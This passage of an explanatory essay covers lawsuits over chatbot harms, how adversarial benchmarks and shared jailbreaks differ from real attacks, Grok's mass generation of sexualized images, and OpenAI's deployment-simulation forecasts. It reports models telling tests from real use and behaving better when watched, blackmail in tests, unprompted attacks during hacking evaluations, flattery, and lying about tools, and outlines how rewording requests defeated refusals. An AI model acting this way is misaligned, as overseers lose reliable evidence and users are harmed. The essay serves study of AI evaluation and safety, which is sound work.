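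Other suits concern users who attacked somebody else. A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, and a *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed by Elizabeth Mall, alleges that ChatGPT assisted and encouraged the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss another suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow of one victim has told the court that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

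On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in state court. Their main allegation is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also say that users can easily get around some safeguards and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Florida filed a similar suit in June. In September a federal judge returned it to state court, a decision about where to hear the case (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

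By alleging deception, the states avoid much of the argument about foreseeable use, because they can try to prove that a safety statement was misleading without proving that OpenAI should have predicted a particular user's behavior. The states say the app's age ratings contribute to a false appearance of safety, while in *Raine* OpenAI cites its age rule in its defense. If OpenAI rarely enforces that rule, the rule would help the states more than it helps OpenAI.

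### Can a company fail to foresee what its own rules forbid?

The plaintiffs can point to strong evidence that OpenAI expected some users to talk to ChatGPT about self-harm. The company's rules prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm, and its safety filter for outside developers has had a self-harm category since 2022. OpenAI has also published an estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, but it did so in October 2025, too late to show what the company knew when Raine died.

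If a company's software checks for a kind of use every day, that is probably enough to defeat the claim that the use was unforeseeable. California's standard jury instruction on product misuse requires the maker to prove that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary" that it was not reasonably foreseeable and should count as the sole cause of the harm.

The best reply is that knowing a kind of misuse exists is different from foreseeing a particular act. A bank hires guards because it expects robberies, but it doesn't know which customer will commit one. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. A filter that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others will flag about 10,090 people, fewer than 1% of whom are planning an attack.

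This reply is stronger against a claim that OpenAI failed to warn the police than against a claim that its chatbot was defectively designed. If the claim is that OpenAI should have called the police, 10,000 false reports would do serious harm, so the company needs good evidence about the individual. If the claim is that the chatbot should have stopped discussing an attack, each mistake is an over-refusal. OpenAI can design the chatbot to stop without knowing who the attacker is, just as Fabergé could print a warning without knowing who would pour its cologne on a candle.

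The reply is also weaker once the company has information about the particular person. Michigan Public (2026) reports that families are suing OpenAI over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The families allege that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and failed to tell the authorities. If so, the company had already singled out the account, and the dispute is about how serious the warning signs were and what OpenAI should have done about them. The 377 flagged messages in *Raine* raise a similar question, but an automatic flag that no employee saw is weaker evidence of what the company knew. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT directed Raine to help more than 100 times may also count against the company, since it suggests that the system repeatedly detected the danger.

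A company can also argue that a user who evades its safeguards breaks the chain of causation. A user who lies about the reason for a question withholds information the chatbot needed to refuse. New York's highest court accepted a similar argument when it excused the maker of a molding machine whose customer had cut through the safety gate. But cutting through a gate takes tools and a deliberate decision, while a distressed teenager may type a false excuse in one sentence. The argument is stronger if the evasion took skill or persistence, and weaker if the company already knew that an easy method worked. Tests published after a death, such as those by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, can show that evasion was easy, but not that the company knew this at the time.

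Even a foreseeable failure may not have caused the death. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone responsible for another person's suicide, although they make exceptions. The families will need evidence that a safer response would probably have made a difference, while OpenAI will point to risk factors that existed before the use of ChatGPT. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims will depend on causation and the facts of each case. The company's rules and filters are of little help in determining causation.

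If every rule and filter becomes evidence against the company that created it, a cautious lawyer may advise having fewer of them. American courts generally do not let a plaintiff use repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, partly to avoid discouraging repairs, but that protection doesn't cover precautions that already existed. The incentive to have fewer precautions is weaker because courts consider what a reasonable maker would have known, as well as what the company actually knew. A developer that never looked for conversations about suicide could therefore still be liable. A court can limit the problem further by treating a filter as proof that the company expected the misuse, and judging separately whether the filter was good enough.

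## How far are adversarial test prompts from what people type?

The best-known sets of adversarial prompts differ measurably from ordinary conversations with chatbots. Researchers know much less about how closely these prompts resemble what hostile users type, because no large public collection of real attacks exists. Partial records suggest that hostile requests range from blunt demands to instructions that look like routine office work, and that a rare kind of request can become common within days.

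### Distance from ordinary conversations

Kaur used two methods to compare two of these sets, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400), with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. One method scored how many words two texts share, giving unusual words more weight. The other used a small language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Under both methods, identical texts score 1 and texts with nothing in common score about 0.

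The benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other by the first method and 0.19 by the second. They scored only 0.057 and 0.055 against the ordinary queries.

Part of that gap would appear with any collection on a narrow subject. Five hundred recipes would also resemble each other more than they resembled general traffic. Kaur's comparison doesn't include how similar two ordinary queries are to each other. People ask chatbots about so many things that such a pair might also score about 0.055.

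On two further measures, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the ordinary queries. Replacing one with the other therefore changes the test distribution, Q, considerably, even though both are meant to test for the same weakness.

Kaur acknowledges that LMSYS-Chat-1M samples only ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks, as their designers intend. Kaur thinks building a public collection of real attacks matters more than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

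### Harmful requests without the alarming words

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue that the same two sets are also unlike real attacks. In many of the prompts, the writer names a crime outright or mentions wanting to avoid getting caught. The prompts are also repetitive. By one measure of similarity, only about 11% of AdvBench's prompts had no near-duplicate in the set, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. A model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse its near-copies too, so AdvBench's 520 prompts provide much less evidence than 520 distinct requests would.

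To test how the alarming language affects responses, Golchin and Wetter removed near-duplicates and had a language model rewrite each remaining request. The rewrite was supposed to remove that language but keep the harmful aim and all the relevant details. They sent both versions to ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They counted a rewritten request as successful only if the response was harmful and practical enough to use in the real world. They then repeated the experiment on StrongREJECT, a third set not used when designing the rewriting, with Claude Sonnet 4 in place of Sonnet 3.7.

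| Prompt set | Success rate, original wording | Success rate, rewritten once |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (207 prompts) | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench (200 prompts) | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT (288 prompts) | 3.54% | 88.06% |

These are averages across the ten models, but the change was large for nearly all of them. For example, the success rate for GPT-4o on AdvBench rose from 0% to about 81%. When the rewriting model could revise its failed attempts, success rates rose to between 90% and 100% for every model.

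GPT-5.1 did both the rewriting and the judging, so if it overlooked cases in which its rewriting had made a request harmless, the rates are too high. The rewriting also changed more than individual words, so the experiment can't show that the words alone caused the refusals. Even if half of the successes on AdvBench were mistakes, though, the rate would still be about 44%, more than ten times the original rate.

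Golchin and Wetter's claim about real attackers has less support. They write that even minimally skilled bad actors rarely use such overt language, but they did not collect real attacks to check. Their experiment shows that the models were vulnerable to careful wording, but it does not show that most hostile users use it.

Still, the result means that an unrealistic test may be too easy, because its prompts can differ from those of capable attackers as well as those of ordinary users. If all 1,000 hostile conversations in the first section's invented day were as blunt as AdvBench and failed 4% of the time, there would be 40 failures. If 100 of them used careful wording and failed 88% of the time, while the rest still failed 4% of the time, there would be 124. A maker may be correct that nobody types the benchmark's prompts, and the harm rate among its hostile users may still be about three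 times what the benchmark reports.

### Jailbreaks that people shared

Some of the earliest evidence on real attacks comes from prompts that people posted for others to copy. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mainly from the labels users had given them, and had three people check a sample of 400 prompts.

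The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts. Most shared only one, but 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The five most effective jailbreaks worked about 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. After OpenAI responded, about 71% of the jailbreaks worked less than 10% of the time against the version of ChatGPT released in November 2023.

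These jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. HarmBench's direct requests average about 18 tokens, according to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026). The two counts may divide words differently, but that would not explain a thirtyfold gap. A more likely explanation is that a shared jailbreak is often a long preamble to which each user adds a question, while HarmBench supplies only the questions. A tester who sends only those questions imitates someone who hasn't looked for a jailbreak online, and would have to add a jailbreak to imitate someone who has.

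A collection of shared prompts shows which attacks exist, but not how often people use them. Readers can't tell from it whether nobody copied a given jailbreak or 10,000 people did.

Conversation records could help estimate how often people type adversarial prompts. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) examined 2.2 million conversations from six public collections, two of them from red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON. They classed about 110,000 as jailbreak attempts, successful or not. In a sample of about 104,000 conversations of all kinds, the jailbreaks were hardly more complex than the rest by measures such as vocabulary, readability and predictability, though the successful ones were somewhat longer. Creo and colleagues conclude that users are "stuck" at a certain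 level of complexity and that the supposed arms race between attackers and defenders has limits.

That conclusion depends heavily on how they defined a jailbreak. They counted a conversation as an attempted jailbreak if software rated the user's side as toxic, so an insult could count as an attempt and a polite request for bomb instructions could count as normal. Most requests of the kind that Golchin and Wetter rewrote would probably have been counted as normal. The study is better evidence that crude hostility is common than that skilled attacks are rare.

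The people in public collections may also be unusual. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) explains that users of WildChat, one such collection, got free access to GPT models in return for agreeing to share their data. People planning a crime have a reason to avoid such a service.

### What companies report about hostile users

AI companies can see far more of what hostile users type, and they publish some of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. These requests make up a "meaningful share" of the hostile activity OpenAI finds. OpenAI also writes that hostile groups mostly use AI to speed up their existing methods.

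Golchin and Wetter's description of real attacks includes being different from everyday prompts, so it doesn't cover requests like these. A scammer who wants a polite email in good English may type exactly what an honest exporter types. These requests also wouldn't work in a test that scores one response at a time, because helping is usually the right response to each request taken alone. A tester would have to imitate an account's whole pattern of activity and check whether the company notices it.

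Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, and 54 had used it to move through a network after breaking in. Four fifths of the accounts had misused Claude Code, the company's coding agent, so a test made only of chat questions would miss how most of these users worked.

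The most dangerous accounts often looked ordinary in the number and type of techniques they used. The group behind a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100, but it used 30 techniques, about the same number as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. It stood out because it used software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack with little human help, which a list of 30 forbidden requests would not reproduce.

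The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample probably overrepresents accounts with long, busy records compared with those of people who asked one dangerous question and left.

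The case studies that companies publish are even more selective. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. In an Associated Press story carried by the radio station WDBO, the company says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. Testers can use these cases to learn what attackers can do, but not how often people attempt such attacks.

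Total bans don't show how common hostile use is. Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million for the second half, and the July update from Anthropic (2026) gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but hostile use may not have risen as much. The company also bans people for breaking its terms of service or for using Claude in unsupported countries, and it does not say how many bans had each cause. Some bans were also errors. Anthropic reversed 42,000 in the first half of 2026 and received 398,000 appeals in that period.

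### The images people made with Grok

Evidence of frequency is much better for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because Grok posted its output publicly. On December 29, 2025, the social network X gave users a feature for altering photos of real people with Grok. Two days later, Musk posted a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini. Users then flooded Grok's account with requests to undress women and children in photos or put them in sexual poses.

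Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted the results for The New York Times. Data from a company that collects posts on X showed that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Three organizations estimated how many were sexual:

| Organization | Images examined | What it counted | Share |
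|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000 from January 1 to 7 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 from December 29 to January 8 | Sexualized images of men, women or children | 65% |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |

The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to decide which were sexual, then had people review a selection. The Center also used AI-assisted analysis. Its broad definition covered anyone in underwear or swimwear. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the 20,000 images met that definition. From this, the Center estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made in those 11 days would meet it.

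Although their percentages differ, all three estimates imply that about two in five of Grok's public images showed women in a sexualized way or with little clothing. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women, which is about 43% of all the images. The Independent reports that the Center's total included almost two million images of women, or a little over 40%.

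The estimate for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few cases, chance could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if the software judged every age correctly. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the Center did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or establish who had consented. The Center's figure of 3 million is therefore an estimate of the number of images, not the number of victims.

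*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technology behind such images, cites an earlier report of the same failure, a May 2025 404 Media article about Grok removing women's clothes in public on X. If a tester had raised the problem then, X could have answered, as Meta did about its chatbots, that such requests were a tiny share of use, and might have been right. Seven months later, that answer was plainly false. Even if every image from the nine days before Musk's post had been sexual, the number of sexual images would have risen nearly sixfold in the next nine days.

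The people responsible needed no skill as attackers, only an easy feature and a prominent example to copy. Many asked openly for what they wanted, which counts against the idea that hostile users avoid overt language. A few test requests in May would have shown whether Grok complied, and the long history of websites for faked sexual images showed that many people would want it to. A tester could not have predicted the scale, which the Times estimated at 1.8 million images of women.

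### Uses that leave no record

Outsiders could count Grok's images on X because anyone could see them. None of the three estimates includes private use on Grok's app and website, where the Times found that users could still make sexual content after X had restricted the public account. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, citing the British charity Internet Watch Foundation, reports that people used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. Even public posts can be hard to study. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* says that X blocked the campaign group AlgorithmWatch's research into sexualized images.

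No company has logs of what people type into models they run on their own computers. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examined 282,154 posts about synthetic intimate images on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Three quarters of the requests for resources were for tools that let people generate images independently, such as models and add-ons. Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download, made up 11.7% of the mentions of particular models, and Grok made up 12.9%. A count based on Grok's logs would miss all the prompts people gave Stable Diffusion.

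Researchers can also overlook harm that is spread across many separate victims. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), another study of 4chan, argues that earlier work neglected the abuse of people who are not famous. The targets are scattered, the public pays little attention, and the images don't travel far. A fake image of a classmate, for example, may circulate among five people.

When attackers use products from several companies, each company records only part of their activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes operations that combined different AI models with ordinary websites and social media accounts. One company might see a translation request and another a request for code, neither of which looks suspicious. A company can also ban only the people it detects, so its records overrepresent clumsy attackers.

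Refusals distort the logs in a different way, because people who don't get what they want stop asking. Suppose 1,000 people want a chatbot to undress someone in a photo. The chatbot refuses, 900 of them give up after one attempt, and the other 100 try 20 times each. The logs contain 2,900 requests. If the chatbot had complied, all 1,000 people might have asked 20 times, making 20,000 requests. The deployment distribution, P, therefore depends partly on the system's behavior.

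A forecast might multiply a new model's failure rate by how common a request was in old logs. If the new model refuses less often than the one that produced the logs, more people will make that request, and the forecast will be too low.

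## Do tests drawn from real conversations predict failures better?

A developer that keeps past conversations can replay them with a new model instead of guessing what people will type. OpenAI's replays were better than adversarially selected prompts at predicting which kinds of prohibited content would become more or less common. But overall, they forecast failure rates no better than assuming the rates would stay the same. They also miss rare failures, and only the developer can run them on current traffic.

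### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation replays earlier real conversations with a new model to predict how it will behave after release. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
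3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that are not yet on the list.
4. Fix the instructions for an automated grader, count the replies in each category of misbehavior, and record the rates as a forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare.

Suppose somebody asked the current model three questions about a rash, and the third was whether to stop taking a medicine. The new model is given all three questions and the current model's answers to the first two, and writes only the third answer.

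In a replay, the test distribution, Q, is a sample of the deployment distribution, P, from when the previous model was in use. Yu and colleagues had to assume that real queries cause failures as often as benchmark prompts in the same category. A replay doesn't need that assumption because it uses real queries.

The fifth step is unusual because most safety tests produce a score that nobody later compares with real use. In a forum post about the method, Williams and colleagues write that safety tests should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards, not just obstacle courses".

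### How good the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. In the main trial, on GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories: eleven types of prohibited content, such as hate, and nine signs of misaligned behavior, such as inventing facts.

The replay was compared with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts selected because earlier models had answered them badly. The other assumed each failure would be as common as with the previous model.

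In 13 cases across three releases, the real rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases (92%), and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the six cases that the Challenging Prompts got wrong concerned extremism, where the prompts never produced a failure and so could not show a change. Without the extremism cases, the replay was right in 9 cases out of 10 and the Challenging Prompts in 7.

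In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were much more accurate than that and some much less. The figures below are failures per 100,000 responses.

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
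|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its worst forecast was for the fake searches first seen with GPT-5.1, which were 21 times as common as predicted. A forecast that assumed no change from GPT-5.2's rate would have been off by a factor of only about three.

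To find the cause of such misses, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own past conversations, which should have reproduced the real failure rates. Often it didn't, because the test environment differed from the product. Without that difference, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a test environment more easily than they can predict what users will do.

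### The hypotheses registered in advance

On March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses and a set of forecasts. On April 20, after the release but before they looked at the outcomes, they replaced the forecasts with new ones from an improved pipeline. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors, and both corrections made their method look worse.

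The first hypothesis, that the replay would beat the assumption of unchanged rates, failed. The replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 steadier ones. A developer can't use that pattern to decide which forecasts to trust, because the developer doesn't learn which rates changed until after the release.

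The second hypothesis was that the replay would beat estimates based on the Challenging Prompts. The final analysis favors the replay, with a p-value of 0.047, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. But Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmation, because they made corrections after seeing the outcomes. The p-value was 0.13 with the March forecasts, the only ones they produced entirely before the release.

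The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 responses. An audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds, which is consistent with the hypothesis. That conclusion assumes the audit detects any behavior that appears at least ten times in the sample. The only evidence of the audit's sensitivity is that it detected one fairly common failure, GPT-5.1's fake searches, in hindsight.

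OpenAI now publishes some forecasts when it releases a model. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicted that prohibited sexual content would rise by 40% compared with GPT-5.5, from 0.05% to 0.07%, and that unacceptable mental health responses would fall by about 40%. OpenAI did not correct for the number of categories it compared, so at the threshold it used, ten comparisons could produce about one apparent change by chance.

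The same document concedes that OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much. Improving the method is worthwhile, but a company that keeps changing it before checking its forecasts will never learn how accurate they were. OpenAI could avoid this by running the old version of the simulation alongside the new one for one more release.

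### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and label each one as a test or a real conversation. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of runs from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of replayed conversations.

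The tests were recognizable partly by their exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mislabeled often came from users who were trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognize a test may behave differently in one. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. If it recognizes 99% of test runs as tests, the test will show a failure rate of 0.01%, about a hundredth of the rate in use. Adding more prompts of the same kind won't correct this underestimate, and neither will matching the topics of real conversations if the model can still recognize the test by its format.

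A test can also overstate the risk of failure if a model behaves worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which the model worked on simulated hacking challenges. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, the model took malicious actions, such as attacking outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the institute does not yet know how much that affected the model's actions.

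A model that can recognize a test when asked may not notice one unprompted or act on it. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Consistent with this, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much less often when it said it was being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

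Models from other companies can also distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of tests and real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

Li and colleagues also found a weakness in replays. Every model they tried rated conversations with Claude models as more realistic than those with GPT or Gemini models. The difference remained even after they regenerated the last nine messages, so the earlier messages still carried traces of the model that wrote them. They recommend replaying conversations from the same family as the model being tested. OpenAI does this when it replays ChatGPT conversations with a new GPT model, but an outsider who replays them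 with Claude does not.

Replays are harder for agents, which edit files and use online services. An unreleased model running on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has a second model simulate the tools' responses, using a copy of the original code and records of earlier tool use. In a trial on employees' coding tasks, a judge asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the second model didn't have the code and records, the judge chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time.

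The simulation was less convincing for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, and the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tasks. The rate in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models, was 0.76%. A commenter on the forum post by Williams and colleagues suggests that tool errors and unexpectedly changed files prompt such thoughts in both real use and replays.

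Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior in this replay, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra might have behaved better partly because it suspected a test. OpenAI checked for this by excluding every task in which either model mentioned such a suspicion, and Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. This suggests that stated suspicions don't explain the difference, but a model can also recognize a test without mentioning it.

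For situations too unusual to appear in past traffic, testers can instead try to make invented scenarios more convincing. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried this with Petri, a tool in which one model makes up a scenario and plays everyone and everything that the tested model deals with. They had a copy of the tested model criticize each move and choose the most realistic version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the invented record as more realistic than a genuine one in 26% of comparisons, up from 10%. GPT-5.5 did so in only 6%, up from 1%.

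The changes also affected which failures appeared. Sonnet 4.6 refused when the original scenarios made the harm obvious, but it more often went along with harm hidden in routine work. GPT-5.5 did better because the realistic scenarios no longer provoked drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator without being asked. An unrealistic test can therefore mislead a developer about which failures to fix, as well as how often failures occur.

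### Conversations that a replay leaves out

OpenAI's main study excluded users who had not agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. It also excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' apps built on OpenAI's models. People with something to hide have a reason to use a Temporary Chat or refuse permission. If the excluded conversations made up a fifth of the total and failed five times as often as the rest, the overall failure rate would be 1.8 times the forecast. The check after release would not reveal the difference, because it leaves out the same conversations.

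Rare failures are a second gap. OpenAI says deployment simulation can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. OpenAI therefore presents the method as a supplement to red teaming.

Users may also change what they ask. Replaying requests to Grok from early December 2025 would have given little hint of the millions of sexualized images that users generated after the new photo feature arrived a few weeks later. Williams and colleagues warn that their good results across similar GPT-5 models do not show that the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

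The new model also writes only one reply, so it never has to continue a conversation after its own bad reply. Early experiments at OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but that may not hold for every kind of failure. Emotional reliance plausibly builds over a long exchange, and GPT-5.4 encouraged it three times as often as the replay had predicted. The mismatch between the test environment and the product could also explain that underestimate.

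### When users like the failure

Even a test on live users can give the wrong answer, as OpenAI found in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. In an A/B test before the release, OpenAI compared the ratings and behavior of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI's standard tests also looked good, but some of its expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off.

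OpenAI sided with the users and completed the release on April 25. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to launch as "the wrong call" and admits that none of the tests required for release had measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user.

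The A/B test's inputs were about as realistic as possible, since they came from real people pursuing their own aims. OpenAI's mistake was to treat users' approval as evidence that the responses were good. Flattery is a failure that users tend to approve of. Someone whose bad business plan is praised may click the thumbs-up button and discover the problem months later. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

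The same bias had probably entered the model's training. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. An A/B test based on similar ratings was poorly suited to detecting this bias.

Replaying old conversations might have caught the problem, but only if the grader had been told to look for flattery or the search for new misbehavior had recognized it as a fault. Real use did eventually reveal the problem. OpenAI monitored conversations and feedback over the weekend after the release, and by Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block a release over such concerns even when A/B tests look good. A maker who answers a failed safety test with user satisfaction figures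 is relying on the kind of evidence that misled OpenAI here.

### Only the company has the conversations

In a deployment simulation, the company under scrutiny selects the conversations, writes the grader's instructions and counts the failures. If the company registers its forecast publicly, it can't quietly change the prediction, but outsiders still have to trust its count of what happened. A court can order a company to hand over chat logs, as in the New York Times case, but most testers can't.

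Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether public conversations could substitute for private traffic. Both work at OpenAI, so they could compare the results from each. They took about 100,000 WildChat conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 and had five newer OpenAI models write the final reply. The estimated failure rates were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that occurs once in 100 responses from one that occurs once in 100,000.

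WildChat is less useful for comparing similar models. Predictions based on it correctly identified the better of two GPT-5 models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also much worse for failures in agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task or lying about tools. In six such categories, prediction errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two thirds of WildChat conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting, so an agent has few chances to make these mistakes.

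Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies, and compared the result with a ranking based on Petri's invented, adversarial scenarios. For the 11 models in both rankings, the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. This is surprising because Petri tests for serious problems such as deception and resistance to oversight, while WildChat consists mainly of brief, ordinary chats.

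Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the WildChat ranking and Petri's overall score. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency toward safe behavior that also holds when the stakes are high. If so, outsiders could use a cheap public test to learn something about dangers it never directly examines. Alternatively, common faults such as invented facts and badly judged refusals may determine much of Petri's overall score. In that case, the agreement is little evidence about serious dangers, and Petri's score is a less specific measure of them than it appears. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. Comparing the WildChat ranking with Petri's scores for deception or resistance to oversight alone would help to decide. More simply, newer models may do better on both tests, which would by itself produce much of the agreement.

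An OpenAI model also judged the responses, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may have favored OpenAI's products. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was another OpenAI model, so a judge from a different company would have been a better check.

They propose that AI companies help build newer public collections of conversations from people who consent, and check them against private traffic. Outsiders could then run the tests themselves, but would still need the companies to repeat the checks. The threefold error applies to OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.4, and an outsider who uses WildChat on a newer model or another company's model cannot tell whether the error is larger.

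## Whose vulnerability counts when the average user is safe?

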